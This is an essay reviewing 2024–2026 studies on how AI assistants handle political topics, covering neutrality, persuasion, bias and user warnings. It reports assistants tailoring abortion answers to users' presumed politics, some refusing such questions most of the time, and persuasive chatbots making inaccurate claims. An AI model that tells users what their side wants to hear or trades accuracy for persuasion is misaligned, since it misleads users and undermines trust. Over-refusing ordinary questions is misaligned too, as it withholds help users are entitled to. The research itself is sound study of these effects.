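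There is direct evidence that people like to see several sides on questions about values. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Stray's definition of neutrality, maximum equal approval, by asking 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues such as abortion and gun control. Some answers argued for one side, some gave each side a short paragraph and closed by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree, and the rest were the models' ordinary answers.

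People on opposite sides of an issue approved of the balanced answers almost equally, with an average gap below 5%. Their approval was less than 10% lower than for answers that argued their own side, so a company could give balanced answers without losing many partisan users. But the study covered only disagreements about values, such as whether to tax carbon, not factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. It also didn't test refusals as a separate kind of answer.

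### What people choose

People's choices look more partisan than their stated preferences. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots on the same model, GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets and was told to reflect left-wing principles, while the other searched right-leaning outlets and was told to reflect right-wing principles. In one experiment, 293 American adults saw examples of the outlets each chatbot used, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning one and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one, and then chose one of the chatbots to check eight headlines.

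Among liberals, 88.8% picked the left-leaning chatbot, as did three-quarters of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The experiment offered no neutral option, so it doesn't contradict the 45% who say they want one. Most liberals and conservatives chose outlets closer to their own politics, which suggests that an assistant that let users choose its sources would often draw on outlets they already agree with.

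People who use assistants for news may also be more likely than the general public to prefer sources that share their views. People with that preference tend to be very interested in news and to place themselves on the left or right, and so do people who use chatbots for news. This is an inference from two separate sets of figures. If it is right, a company guided by its heaviest news users could drift away from what most people say they want.

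Some assistants already adjust to the user's politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared how six AI systems answered questions about abortion when the user's political identity changed. GPT refused only 7% of the time, while the others refused between 76% and 100%. When they answered, every system except Google's Gemma moved towards the user's presumed position. DeepSeek gave liberal answers to everyone except strong conservatives, who got strongly anti-abortion ones. Users might be satisfied with such answers without knowing that other people had received different ones.

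### How far a chatbot can move voters

In the best-known experiment on political persuasion, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to be respectful and factual (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

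The chatbots had more effect on opponents than on supporters. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale still supports Trump, so this doesn't mean that 3.9% of them changed their vote. Lin and colleagues found similar effects in Canada and Poland, and larger ones on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, presumably because people had weaker opinions about it.

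Facts and evidence persuaded people more than emotional appeals, but some of the facts were wrong. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. A larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 participants, found that the settings that made models most persuasive also made them less accurate. Vargiu and Nai conclude that persuasion and accuracy trade off against each other. Including many specific facts in an answer may therefore make it both more convincing and more likely to contain a mistake.

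These effects are larger than the average effect of political advertising in earlier research, but a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign advert when an experiment compared the two directly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes the experiment, which involved 5,267 people and covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Some talked to a chatbot and others watched an advert of 30 to 60 seconds.

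Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the participants in Lin and colleagues' study also knew the AI would try to persuade them. They had agreed to talk to it. Outside an experiment, people can leave, and they hear from many other sources. But someone who asks an assistant for the news doesn't expect an argument and may be less on guard.

### Influence without an attempt to persuade

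*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024; presented at ACL 2025) reports an experiment closer to ordinary use. Its lead author, Jillian Fisher, also led the position paper arguing that perfect neutrality is impossible. The researchers assigned 299 Republicans and Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them that the model might be biased.

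In the first task, participants learned about obscure political topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Most used the chatbot like a search engine, and in 80.7% of first messages they just asked what the topic was. The biased models still often moved people's opinions, even when the model leaned against their party. In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget between four services, discussed their plan with the chatbot and then revised it. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot leaned against their party.

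| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All of these changes except the last were statistically significant. The models used much the same persuasion techniques but differed in emphasis. For example, the conservative model put more emphasis on security, while the liberal one put more on fairness. Checking individual facts would not reveal this kind of slant.

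On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral model also shifted both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction, so much that the liberal model had no further effect. A company therefore can't assume that an assistant has no influence just because nobody told it to take a side. The study measured only immediate effects, used an old model and mostly covered subjects people knew little about, but people often know little about breaking news too.

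AI summaries can influence people even without a conversation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health issues, with or without an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes towards their own position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Only summaries that stressed harms clearly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who trusted AI and on people who knew less about the issue.

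AI summaries of news may also reduce slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) found that summaries of articles from 15 outlets were 82.8% accurate on average and less politically biased than the originals. But the study audited the texts and didn't test what readers believed afterwards. Readers may not notice small improvements. In an experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), replacing emotive words in partisan articles with milder ones had no detectable effect on how conservative readers judged the articles. The researchers concluded that readers respond more to how an article frames its argument than to individual words.

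### Whether warnings help

Noticing bias did not seem to protect people in Fisher and colleagues' experiment. About 54% of those who used a biased model recognised the bias, and the model influenced them about as much as it influenced the others. People who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, but only in some comparisons. These results are tentative because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign who recognised the bias or who knew more about AI.

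The evidence for explicit warnings is stronger. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model that tried to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that a company or person can prompt AI to persuade, and that AI may present information selectively. The warning reduced the average change in their views by about 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the model would argue did not help significantly more, and the warning did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI.

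A warning about bias can also make a correct answer less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a model that argued for economists' consensus view. The correction had 28% less effect on participants who first read that the model was biased against their party, and they wrote more and argued more. Among participants who had strongly held the misconception, 22.1% of those who saw the warning abandoned it completely, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no warning.

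Neither experiment tested the same warning on both right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether warnings make people more discerning or only more sceptical.

### From trust to legitimacy

People can trust an assistant for bad reasons or when it is wrong, so high trust doesn't establish that the assistant is legitimate. An assistant is legitimate if it has a rightful claim to its role, so that even people who dislike a particular answer have good reason to accept how the assistant reached it. In He and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot's correct verdict on a true headline raised people's trust in the headline by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, while a wrong verdict lowered it by 0.96. The chatbot's politics made little difference to how far people followed it.

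People can also distrust a source that is right. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the model gave all participants the same kind of correction, but those who had read that it was biased believed it less. A politician could use the same method to discredit accurate answers. If companies treated every loss of trust as a fault in the assistant, they would reward such attacks.

There is still a good argument for letting public preference settle the assistant's role. Nobody elected AI companies to judge the news, and the people affected arguably have a better claim to decide. An accurate assistant is also of limited use if half the country ignores it. Stray and colleagues argue that neutrality is meant to keep both sides' trust, and that one source everyone trusts is better than rival sources for hostile groups. The public's preferences also look more reasonable than sceptics might expect,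 since many people want impartial news and will accept an answer that includes their opponents' case.

One argument against relying on people's preferences is that a company would have to decide whose preferences count, which is itself an editorial decision. Most people rarely or never ask an assistant about the news, the heaviest users are more partisan, and preferences differ between countries. The assistant may also influence what people prefer. If its answers gradually move users towards one side, their later approval is weak evidence that the answers were fair.

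An answer can harm people who aren't users. If an assistant reports that police have arrested the finance minister, the minister's opponents might rate the answer highly, but their approval doesn't make it true or fair to the minister. Users' preferences are a poor guide to any question that evidence can settle. They are more useful for deciding length, tone and how to present a disagreement about values, where no evidence could show that one side's preference is mistaken.

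Public opinion can also help companies set rules about facts, depending on how they ask for it. Stray and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should choose principles without knowing their position in society, so that they can't tailor them to their advantage. A company could ask people whether an assistant should correct false claims by politicians of any party, before they know whose claims it will correct. Their answers would be a better basis for a rule than ratings from people who have just seen the assistant contradict their side.
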